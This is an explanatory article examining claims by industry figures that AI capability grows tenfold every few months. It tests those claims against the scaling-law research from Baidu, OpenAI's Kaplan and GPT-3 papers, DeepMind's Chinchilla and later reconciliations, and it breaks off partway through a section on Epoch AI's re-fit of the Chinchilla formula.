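# Scaling laws for language models and the claim that AI capability grows tenfold every few months

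## The tenfold claim and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of the words so far. Scaling laws for language models are relations, found by experiment, between the resources used to train such a model and the size of its prediction errors. According to a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, these laws predict "coarse-but-useful measures" of capability and let a research team propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it will produce something valuable.

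Industry figures often make the bolder claim that AI grows tenfold every few months or every year, and some cite the scaling laws as the reason. Some versions of the claim are about chips or prices, and others are about what the models can do.

### The claim and its versions

The fastest version of the claim comes from Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI. Answering questions by video at the Bosch Connected World conference in Berlin in late February 2024, he said the "compute coming online" for AI appeared to be increasing "by a factor of 10 every six months". New Atlas, in *Elon Musk: AI will run out of electricity and transformers in 2025*, and IoT World Today, in *Elon Musk on the Future of AI, Self-Driving Cars*, both carry the quotation. Compute means computing power, so Musk was describing new capacity, the chips that companies are switching on for any purpose. He immediately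 added that the rate could not last, or the total would exceed the mass of the universe.

Tenfold in six months is a hundredfold a year, or a doubling every 1.8 months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that newly added capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since. The number also changed in retelling. Bizcommunity reported that Musk told the Bosch audience computing power was "doubling every six months", which is fourfold a year.

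By October 2024 Musk was applying the factor of ten to AI itself. At an investment conference in Riyadh he called the pace difficult to quantify, then said AI was "getting 10 times better per year", which would make it 10,000 times better in four years, or perhaps 100,000 times. The quotation is in New Atlas' *Elon Musk: Mars by 2026, humanity's output eclipsed by AI in 2028*. He made a similar remark on the podcast Moonshots in January 2026, describing "a 10x improvement per year type thing" (Fortune, 2026).

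Musk explained that second remark in the podcast, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). He thought that present models fall two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) short of the achievable "intelligence density per gigabyte", where gigabytes measure the model's file size, and that better algorithms alone could close that gap on the same computer. Computers are also improving, and Dave Blundin, a co-host of the podcast, pointed out that budgets are growing too. The tenfold figure is Musk's impression of the combined effect of these changes. He gave no unit for intelligence, so nobody could check the density he had in mind, even though file size is easy to measure.

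Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a tenfold claim about cost, which does have a unit. In *Three Observations*, posted on 9 February 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compared this with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, or tenfold in five years. His evidence was that the price per token (a small piece of text) fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and its GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over a year and a half, that is about 28-fold a year, much faster than the rate he claimed. The price of a given level of ability can fall even if the best models do not improve.

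R "Ray" Wang, who founded the analyst firm Constellation Research, made his claim about capability itself. "Ray's Law", which he announced in Constellation Research's *Monday's Musings* in April 2025, holds that AI capabilities double every seven months. Wang names no test for checking the doubling, and his arithmetic is off. He gives a two-year increase of 1500%, but a seven-month doubling produces about elevenfold growth, an increase of roughly 980%. A 1500% increase is sixteenfold growth, which requires a six-month doubling, the figure Wang gives in a later television segment, Fox Business' *AI market explodes*.

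Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had been using the six-month doubling since 2024. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024) reports that he gave it as the doubling time of the scaling laws at the company's Build conference, and said that these laws were driving an "intelligence revolution" as Moore's law had driven the information revolution. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* quotes him describing a doubling in "performance" at the Ignite conference later that year.

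The version of the claim that relies most on the research comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), gives no rate. It says that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power", and that over a decade of evidence supports them.

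The table puts the statements that do contain a rate on a common footing.

| Speaker and date | Quantity | Change per year | Time for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, February 2024 | AI compute coming online | 100-fold | 6 months |
| Musk, October 2024 and January 2026 | How good AI is, no unit | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Altman, February 2025 | Price of a given level of AI | 10-fold fall | 12 months |
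| Nadella, 2024 | AI performance, no unit | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Wang, April 2025 | AI capabilities, no unit | 3.3-fold | 23 months |

Only the first row shows tenfold growth in a few months, and it is about hardware. Wang's law, which people might easily group with it, takes almost two years to reach a factor of ten.

### Tokens, loss and training compute

Scaling laws are about a language model's error in predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each new token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate. Suppose the text so far is "She filled the kettle and made a", and it continues "cup of tea". The model might assign 20% to "cup", with "pot" and many others sharing the rest. After "cup", it might assign 90% to "of". After "of", it might assign 50% to "tea" and most of the remainder to "coffee".

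The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Here the three losses are

$$-\ln 0.2 = 1.61, \quad -\ln 0.9 = 0.11, \quad -\ln 0.5 = 0.69$$

and their average is 0.80. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero, so lower is better. Researchers average over a great many tokens, from text that the model did not see in training, and they call the result cross-entropy loss or simply loss.

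Perplexity is the same measurement expressed as the exponential of the loss. In the example it is $e^{0.80}$, or about 2.2, which means that the model predicted as well on average as if it were guessing uniformly among 2.2 tokens. Some papers call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

No model can bring the loss on real text down to zero. The woman in the sentence about the kettle could want tea or coffee, so even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability between them. This unpredictability sets a floor on the loss. The part above the floor is the reducible loss, the only part that more resources can remove.

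Training removes some of it by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its predictions. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, computes the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Repeating this over an enormous body of text is called pretraining. The total number of arithmetic operations it takes is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

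Compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. In an example from the textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, a developer with a fixed budget might have to choose between training a model of 20 billion parameters on 40% of the available data and training one of 200 billion parameters on 4%. The developer can use scaling laws to predict which choice yields the lower loss.

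Training compute in this sense is measured for one model, while Musk's "compute coming online" refers to a whole industry, which divides its chips among many competing projects and also uses them to run finished models for customers. The two can grow at different rates for years.

### Power laws and exponential growth

A scaling law is typically a power law, in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In exponential growth, a quantity is multiplied by the same factor each year. A power law has no time variable, so Nadella's six months cannot be derived from a scaling law without also knowing how fast the resources are growing.

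A round number will do as illustration. Let the reducible loss $R$ fall with training compute $C$ as

$$R = a\,C^{-0.05}$$

where $a$ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies $R$ by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold cuts 11% of what is left. To halve $R$ the developer needs $2^{20}$ times the compute, which is about a million.

Now suppose that compute grows by a factor $g$ every year, so that after $t$ years it is $C_0\,g^{t}$. Putting this into the power law gives

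$$R = a\,C_0^{-0.05}\,\left(g^{-0.05}\right)^{t}$$

and the loss shrinks by the same factor every year. It is now following an exponential in time while still following a power law in compute, and there is no contradiction. But the two rates are very far apart. If the training compute of successive models really grew a hundredfold a year, as in Musk's Bosch remark, the yearly factor for the reducible loss would be $100^{-0.05}$, or 0.79. A hundredfold on the input side becomes a fall of about a fifth on the output side. This is the step where the tenfold claim most easily goes wrong, since "exponential" is a correct description of both curves.

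Amodei's sentence is hard to place in this scheme. Taken literally, an exponential increase "with increasing computing power" means that each fixed addition of compute multiplies capability by the same factor, which is a much stronger claim than a power law. He probably meant, more loosely, that compute grows exponentially over time and capability rises with it. For the laws themselves, he links to a 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI growth is exponential. Anthropic research says otherwise* (2026), a Mashable article that Creative Collaboration reposted. That paper's power laws describe loss, so applying them to general cognitive capability requires a further argument.

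The Mashable article disputes Amodei's claim, and cites as one of its main pieces of evidence Anthropic's finding that AI assistance had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. That finding is consistent with steady exponential growth, which requires the growth rate to stay constant, not to double.

Altman describes yet another relationship in the first of his three observations, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount of intelligence, so if resources grow exponentially over time, intelligence grows linearly. Two chief executives have therefore appealed to scaling laws while describing inverse relationships, one with capability as an exponential function of compute and the other with capability as a logarithmic function of compute.

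They can differ so widely because neither has said what the units of capability are. Altman holds, in his third observation, that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. A chart of the same models would therefore show a steep curve if capability were measured by value, but a straight line if it were measured by Altman's "intelligence".

### What "ten times" can mean

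Calling one quantity ten times larger than another makes sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the thing being measured. Operations, dollars and hours all have such a zero, so "ten times the compute" means the same whether one counts in single operations or in trillions. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so it can be used to compare differences but not ratios. A day at 20 °C is ten degrees warmer than a day at 10 °C, but it isn't twice as hot. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, and measured from absolute zero the warmer one is only 3.5% hotter.

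Altman's logarithm is also an interval scale. If a model's training compute is $10^{25}$ FLOP and its intelligence is the base-ten logarithm of that number, its intelligence is 25. Counting the same operations in quadrillions ($10^{15}$) gives 10 instead. Tenfold more compute raises the first figure to 26 and the second to 11. Both rise by one, but the percentage increase is 4% for the first and 10% for the second, so it depends on the choice of unit and is meaningless.

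Composite scores have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale, can show that one model gained more points than another. But its zero is set by convention, so ten times the score would not mean ten times the capability. Percentage scores have a true zero but cannot exceed 100%. A model that goes from 90% to 99% on a test has raised its score by a tenth and cut its errors tenfold, so a speaker can choose whichever figure sounds better.

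The same improvement in a model changes its loss and its perplexity by different factors. When the loss falls from 2 to 1, it halves, while perplexity falls from 7.4 to 2.7, a factor of about 2.7. No rule makes either factor the measure of how much the model improved.

A tenfold claim is safer when stated in hours. Evaluators can express a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, as the hours skilled people need for the same work, so it is meaningful to say that a time horizon has grown tenfold. Claiming that the model is therefore ten times as capable, or as useful, requires a separate argument.

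Testing the tenfold claim therefore means asking whether any measured quantity grows tenfold in six months, or even in a year, and, if one does, whether capability would grow as a result.

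## 2017 to 2020: the first scaling laws

Theorists have studied for decades how a model's error falls as it sees more training examples. Most of their results were power laws with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times the data halves the error. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for such curves in neural networks doing practical work. They found power laws in all four of the fields they tried, but the exponents usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35, which meant that real networks were learning much more slowly than the theory predicted.

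In each field, the team took samples of a large training set, each about twice the size of the last. For each sample, they searched for the model with the smallest error on held-out data. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time across many chips.

| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Error left after tenfold data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words, loss | −0.066 | 86% |
| Predicting characters, loss | −0.094 | 81% |
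| Translation, share of tokens wrong | −0.128 | 74% |
| Speech, share of characters wrong | −0.299 | 50% |
| Images, first guess wrong | −0.309 | 49% |
| Images, all of first five guesses wrong | −0.488 | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. Ten times as much data halves a speech recogniser's errors but reduces the loss of a model that predicts words by only 14%. The two image rows describe the same networks and pictures and differ only in how leniently the answers are scored, so either row could be used to quote a rate of improvement for these networks.

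Changing the design of a network moved its curve up or down without changing the slope. Two quite different designs for predicting words gave almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that made any curve steeper, and they had no theory to explain the values of the exponents.

They also could not show where the curves end. They expected three regions: one where the model has too little data to do better than guessing, then the power law, then a floor of irreducible error. They saw the floor only in toy problems. On their largest samples the errors did drift above the line, but they attributed this to poor tuning because more tuning closed much of the gap. That explanation was reasonable, but it would have made a real bend in the curve hard to recognise. They ran out of memory on the largest jobs, and some runs took six weeks. Above all, they had plotted error against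 data, so a developer could not use their curves to predict the error a given amount of compute would achieve.

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) gave a single formula for error in terms of both data and model size. They used it to predict the errors of large vision and language models from those of small ones.

### The OpenAI experiments

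In January 2020, OpenAI released *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, the paper that Amodei linked to in 2026. They trained many Transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, and recorded the loss of each. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

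The text was WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. It contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and the team kept 660 million of those tokens for testing. To see how the amount of data affected the results, they also trained on smaller portions, down to 22 million tokens.

They also varied the shape of the networks, including the number of layers, their width, and the internal dimensions of each layer. Shape had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and the same number of parameters. They varied the length of the passages too, and the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments of its parameters.

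The trend also held for text that did not come from Reddit. When the team tested the same models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, the loss was somewhat higher than on the Reddit pages but fell in parallel as the models grew.

### Three laws and what each holds fixed

The results fit three power laws, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens in the dataset and $C$ the training compute:

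$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Compute here is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOP. The exponents are what matter for growth. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them.

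Each law describes what happens when one resource is scarce and the others are not.

| Scarce resource | What the law assumes about the rest | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Ample data, training almost to the point where the loss stops falling | 84% | about 9,100-fold |
| Data | A large model, training stopped when the test loss stops falling | 80% | about 1,500-fold |
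| Compute | The best model size for the budget, ample data, small batches | 89% | about a million-fold |

Large batches let many chips work in parallel, which saves time but wastes some compute. Most of the runs had used the same batch size, so the team calculated how much compute each would have needed with very small batches, and fitted the compute law to those adjusted figures. The unadjusted figures give an exponent of 0.057, but the team recommends using the adjusted exponent, 0.050, for predictions.

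A fourth formula covers the case where parameters and data are both limited:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

For this formula the team refitted all four constants and got $\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4\times10^{13}$ and $D_c = 1.8\times10^{13}$. Suppose a developer has 22 billion tokens and can't get more. The formula gives a loss of 2.37 for a model with a billion parameters, 2.12 for ten billion and 2.02 for a hundred billion. Even an infinitely large model would only reach 2.00. The last few figures are for models much larger than any that OpenAI had tested. According to the paper, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from having too little.

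Compute is tied to the other two quantities by a rule of thumb that the field still uses: training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which adds four. So

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens processed}$$

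The estimate leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the passage. For the models in the study that cost was small.

### What tenfold compute buys

The compute law has the same exponent as the earlier round-number illustration, so ten times the compute leaves 89% of the loss. Putting some actual budgets into the formula gives these losses:

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Fall from the row above |
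|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

The first 9 extra petaflop/s-days lower the loss by 0.29. The last 9,000 lower it by 0.20.

On a chart with logarithmic axes, the five points form a straight line. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the law shows why:

$$\ln L = \text{constant} - 0.05\,\ln C$$

This is the equation of a line with a slope of −0.05. Many people have taken that line to show steady progress, which is fair as long as they remember that both axes are logarithmic. Each step to the right multiplies the compute by ten, and each equal step down cuts the loss by the same percentage. Every step to the right therefore costs the developer ten times as much as the one before. On ordinary axes, the same data would make a curve that drops sharply and then runs almost level. Kaplan and colleagues say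 explicitly that power laws of this kind mean diminishing returns.

Altman's rule that intelligence is roughly the log of resources follows from the compute law if intelligence is measured as the negative logarithm of the loss. The experiments provide no reason to prefer that measure to the loss itself.

A developer whose training compute grew tenfold every year would need six years to reach the million-fold increase that halves the loss. The required increase is sensitive to the exponent, and falls to about 190,000-fold at the unadjusted value of 0.057.

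### The advice to build larger models

Kaplan and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text to get the lowest loss. The best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of data as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use about twice the data. With a billion times the compute, the model should be nearly four million times larger and the data less than 300 times larger.

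Larger models learned more from each token, so a large model could reach a given loss after seeing much less text than a small one, and it made sense to stop training it early. The authors calculated that the most efficient run ends when the loss is still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. Researchers at the time usually kept training until it was within about 2%. Training a model 2.7 times larger and stopping at 10% would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", but later work found that the most efficient balance between model size and data needed much more data than they had calculated.

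The Baidu experiments had already given reason for caution. In them, doubling the data called for a word model only about 1.6 times as large, so data had to grow faster than the model. Kaplan and colleagues noted that they had found the reverse.

### Where the line has to end

None of the formulas includes a minimum loss above zero, so they allow the loss to approach zero. The authors wrote that the trends must flatten before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

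"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also identifies a point where its own laws contradict each other. If a developer follows the paper's advice, data grows slowly as compute increases, and the data law then allows the loss to fall only as about $C^{-0.03}$. The compute law has the loss falling as $C^{-0.05}$, so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper puts the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, for a model of a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, at a loss of about 1.7, though the position is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. It conjectures that the crossing might mark the point where a Transformer has learned everything text can reliably teach, and the remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of language itself.

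The factor of a million describes the slope of the line and is not a forecast. Halving a loss of 2.66 would bring it to 1.33, and the laws break down before the loss gets that low.

The missing floor also affects the percentages. If the floor were at 1.0, a value chosen only for illustration, the step from 2.66 to 2.37 would remove 17% of the reducible loss instead of 11% of the total. A later OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), added a floor to the laws for images, video and mathematics problems, and the reducible part closely followed a power law. For language, the floor had to be left out again because even the largest models of 2020 did not yield a meaningful estimate of it.

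Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of contradiction in models of small images. They suspected that training becomes more efficient as models grow, until only the data limits further gains and the compute curve bends to follow the data law. If so, they wrote, the best balance between model size and data might eventually change. They left this as a hypothesis to test.

The 2020 paper lists other caveats. The authors had no solid theory for any of the laws, and acknowledged that this makes it hard to know when to trust the laws. The joint formula fitted the smallest datasets poorly. The authors may have failed to tune a setting that matters, and they did not try higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) for the short runs. They also left a few models out of the fits, such as those with a single layer, but report that including them changes little.

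*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, rates the power law as no more than a good candidate, because these studies ran no statistical tests and did not compare rival formulas. This is slightly unfair to Kaplan and colleagues, who tried other functions, including logarithms, and found that power laws fitted visibly better, though they judged the fit by eye. The evidence is stronger for the compute law, which covers eight orders of magnitude, than for the data law, which covers two or three, because a different curve is much harder to mistake for a power law over a wider range.

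### GPT-3 extends the curve

A much harder test came within months. In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times the size of the largest in the January study. They trained it on 300 billion tokens. The rule of 6 operations gives

$$6 \times 1.75\times10^{11} \times 3\times10^{11} \approx 3.1\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

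or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI followed its own researchers' advice when it trained the GPT-3 series. One of the smaller models, with 2.7 billion parameters, took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million. It was more than seven times larger than RoBERTa-Large but was trained on less than a sixth as many tokens.

The loss kept falling along the line for two more orders of magnitude of compute. Brown and colleagues saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law, though elsewhere in the paper they mention that one can perhaps detect a slight bend. Henighan and colleagues give the fitted curve as

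$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C}{3.47\times10^{8}}\right)^{-0.048}$$

The exponent is nearly the same as in January. Ten times as much compute now lowers the loss by 10%, and the two extra orders of magnitude of compute together lower it by about a fifth. Halving the loss would take 1.9 million times as much compute.

This is impressive as a prediction, because a curve fitted to small models had held for one that cost vastly more to train. Companies need such predictions before they pay for training. It is weaker evidence that the trend continues. GPT-3's compute was within a factor of three of the estimated crossing point, in the range where the authors thought the laws might fail. A slight bend there could have been the start of the flattening, or it could have come from how the models were trained, since the largest ones stopped training before their loss settled.

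### What the authors claimed

Kaplan and colleagues measured only the loss, not performance on tasks. They left for later the question of whether lower loss would make language models better at the tasks people want them to do. They suggested that smooth improvement in the loss could hide what look like sudden changes in ability, much as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

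Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks and found that many improved with scale. But they also pointed out that the loss has a weakness as a measure because it weights every token equally. Predicting "pot" where the writer put "cup" can add as much to the loss as getting a sum wrong.

Ability can also keep improving when loss barely falls. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to predict images and trained them further to label pictures. As the models grew, their labelling kept improving along a power law even after the prediction loss had nearly reached its floor. So an 11% fall in loss could accompany a small or a large gain in ability, and the 2020 laws have no term for that gain.

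The scaling laws also have no term for time. Amodei co-wrote all three OpenAI papers and led the work on GPT-3. But the laws he helped publish in 2020 predict a slow decline in loss, not the exponential increase in capability that he attributed to scaling laws in 2026.

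## 2022 to 2026: corrections to the laws

The 2020 laws came with advice to use most extra compute for larger models, which proved wrong within about two years. Since then, researchers have revised almost every number in the laws, including the exponents, the best ratio of text to parameters and the minimum possible loss. They have not overturned the basic finding that loss falls smoothly but slowly as training compute grows.

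### Chinchilla

By early 2022 several developers had built models larger than GPT-3, but most still used roughly 300 billion tokens of training text. Gopher, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether this was the best use of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

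"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways. The first tracked each model's loss through training and noted which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest final loss. The third fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

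| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | $C^{0.50}$ | $C^{0.50}$ |
| Fixed budgets | $C^{0.49}$ | $C^{0.51}$ |
| Fitted formula | $C^{0.46}$ | $C^{0.54}$ |

OpenAI's exponents had been 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data. On the new estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. The training curves implied a best ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model of GPT-3's size would need 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

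The team tested both recommendations at a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP. They trained one model with 4.7 billion parameters, close to the size OpenAI's law recommended, and another with 2.8 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model finished with a lower loss.

In a much larger and now famous test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1%, against 54.4% for Gopher. It also took much less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

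This comparison did not fully isolate the effect of parameters and data, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. DeepMind also had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But the test that used less compute supported the same conclusion, and later studies have mostly confirmed that parameters and data should grow at similar rates.

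### A formula with a floor

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has the floor that the 2020 laws for language lacked:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As in the 2020 laws, $N$ counts parameters and $D$ counts tokens. $E$ is the lowest possible loss. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training text. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

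The best split follows from the rule that training takes about $6ND$ operations. For a budget $C$, a model with $N$ parameters can see $D = C/6N$ tokens. Substituting this gives the loss in terms of $N$ alone:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

Making the model larger shrinks the middle term and increases the last one. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, which means that the derivative with respect to $N$ is zero:

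$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \quad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, both exponents would be exactly one half. Along this best path, both penalties shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss follows a power law in compute:

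$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the fitted values the exponent is about −0.155, and $10^{-0.155}$ is 0.70. Ten times the compute therefore removes 30% of the reducible loss.

The effect on the total loss is much smaller. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula (with constants to four decimal places) gives

$$1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 \approx 1.921$$

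Only 0.227 of this is reducible. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, uses ten times the compute and gives

$$1.6934 + 0.0576 + 0.1025 \approx 1.854$$

The reducible loss has fallen by 30%, but the total loss by only 3.5%. Even infinite parameters and infinite text would lower Chinchilla's total loss by at most 12%.

Repeating the calculation at other sizes shows how the 2020 and 2022 laws fit together. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended the model sizes and token counts below for each compute budget, except those of Chinchilla itself.

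| Parameters and tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Fall in total loss from tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million, 8 billion | $1.9\times10^{19}$ | 2.80 | 12% |
| 10 billion, 205 billion | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | 2.10 | 5.8% |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | $5.9\times10^{23}$ | 1.92 | 3.5% |
| 1 trillion, 21 trillion | $1.3\times10^{26}$ | 1.79 | 1.6% |

The reducible loss falls by about 30% in every row. The top row is in the range OpenAI studied in 2020, and its 12% is close to the 11% given by OpenAI's compute law. OpenAI had fitted a straight line, on a logarithmic chart, to the early part of a curve that bends as it nears the floor.

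If training compute grew tenfold every year, the reducible loss would shrink by 30% a year, while the total loss would shrink by a few per cent, and by less each year. Someone arguing for fast progress can quote the 30% and a sceptic the 3.5%, though both figures describe the same models. Neither percentage measures how useful a model is. The formula puts Gopher's loss only 2.4% above Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

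### Why OpenAI's answer was different

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, explains little of the gap, although Hoffmann and colleagues had reason to blame it. Developers usually lower the rate gradually during training, and OpenAI had used one long schedule for every run. Runs on only a little text therefore ended with the rate still high and the loss higher than necessary.

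Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result and then changed the method one step at a time. They did more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for the best model size at each step. The exponent starts near OpenAI's original figure of 0.88, which OpenAI had adjusted to 0.73 to correct for its large batches.

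| Method | RefinedWeb text | OpenWebText2 text |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of OpenAI's set-up | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, constant rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's compute figures left out the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. This understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, so small models seemed to need far less compute than they did.

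Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises to its full value. OpenAI used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. On a small compute budget, the best run should have ended before the warmup did. Small models needed extra text to finish the warmup, so the best use of a small budget seemed to be a small model trained on a lot of text. This effect disappeared as budgets grew, which made the best model size seem to rise steeply.

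OpenAI's batches were also too large for small models, which trained for only a few hundred steps in total. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and other settings for each model, the exponent was about one half. They did this with a constant learning rate, so the learning-rate schedule, which DeepMind had blamed for the discrepancy, cannot be essential.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much of the same conclusion mainly with algebra. OpenAI had not counted embedding parameters, which are negligible in a large model but can make up most of a small one. Pearce and Song rewrote DeepMind's formula without those parameters and simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. The exponent for model size was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on which constants they used. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with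 all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) later saw the same contrast in networks with only two layers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives an older explanation for the gap, that OpenAI extrapolated from runs that stopped before the loss settled. This is probably not the reason, because Hoffmann and colleagues also found it best to stop training large models early.

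The 2020 curve of loss against compute was more accurate than the advice. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the long warmup and large batches had made the loss look too high, while the missing layer had made the compute look too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the fully corrected curve is almost the same as the original. Pearce and Song found something similar in their simulation. They fitted OpenAI's formula, which has no floor on loss, and got an exponent for total loss of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from OpenAI's unadjusted 0.057.

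### Errors in DeepMind's own fit

DeepMind's formula also had a problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce it. They did not have the original data, so they read the position and colour of each point in one of DeepMind's charts and converted them into model size, compute and loss. This gave them data on 245 training runs, and they excluded five as outliers.

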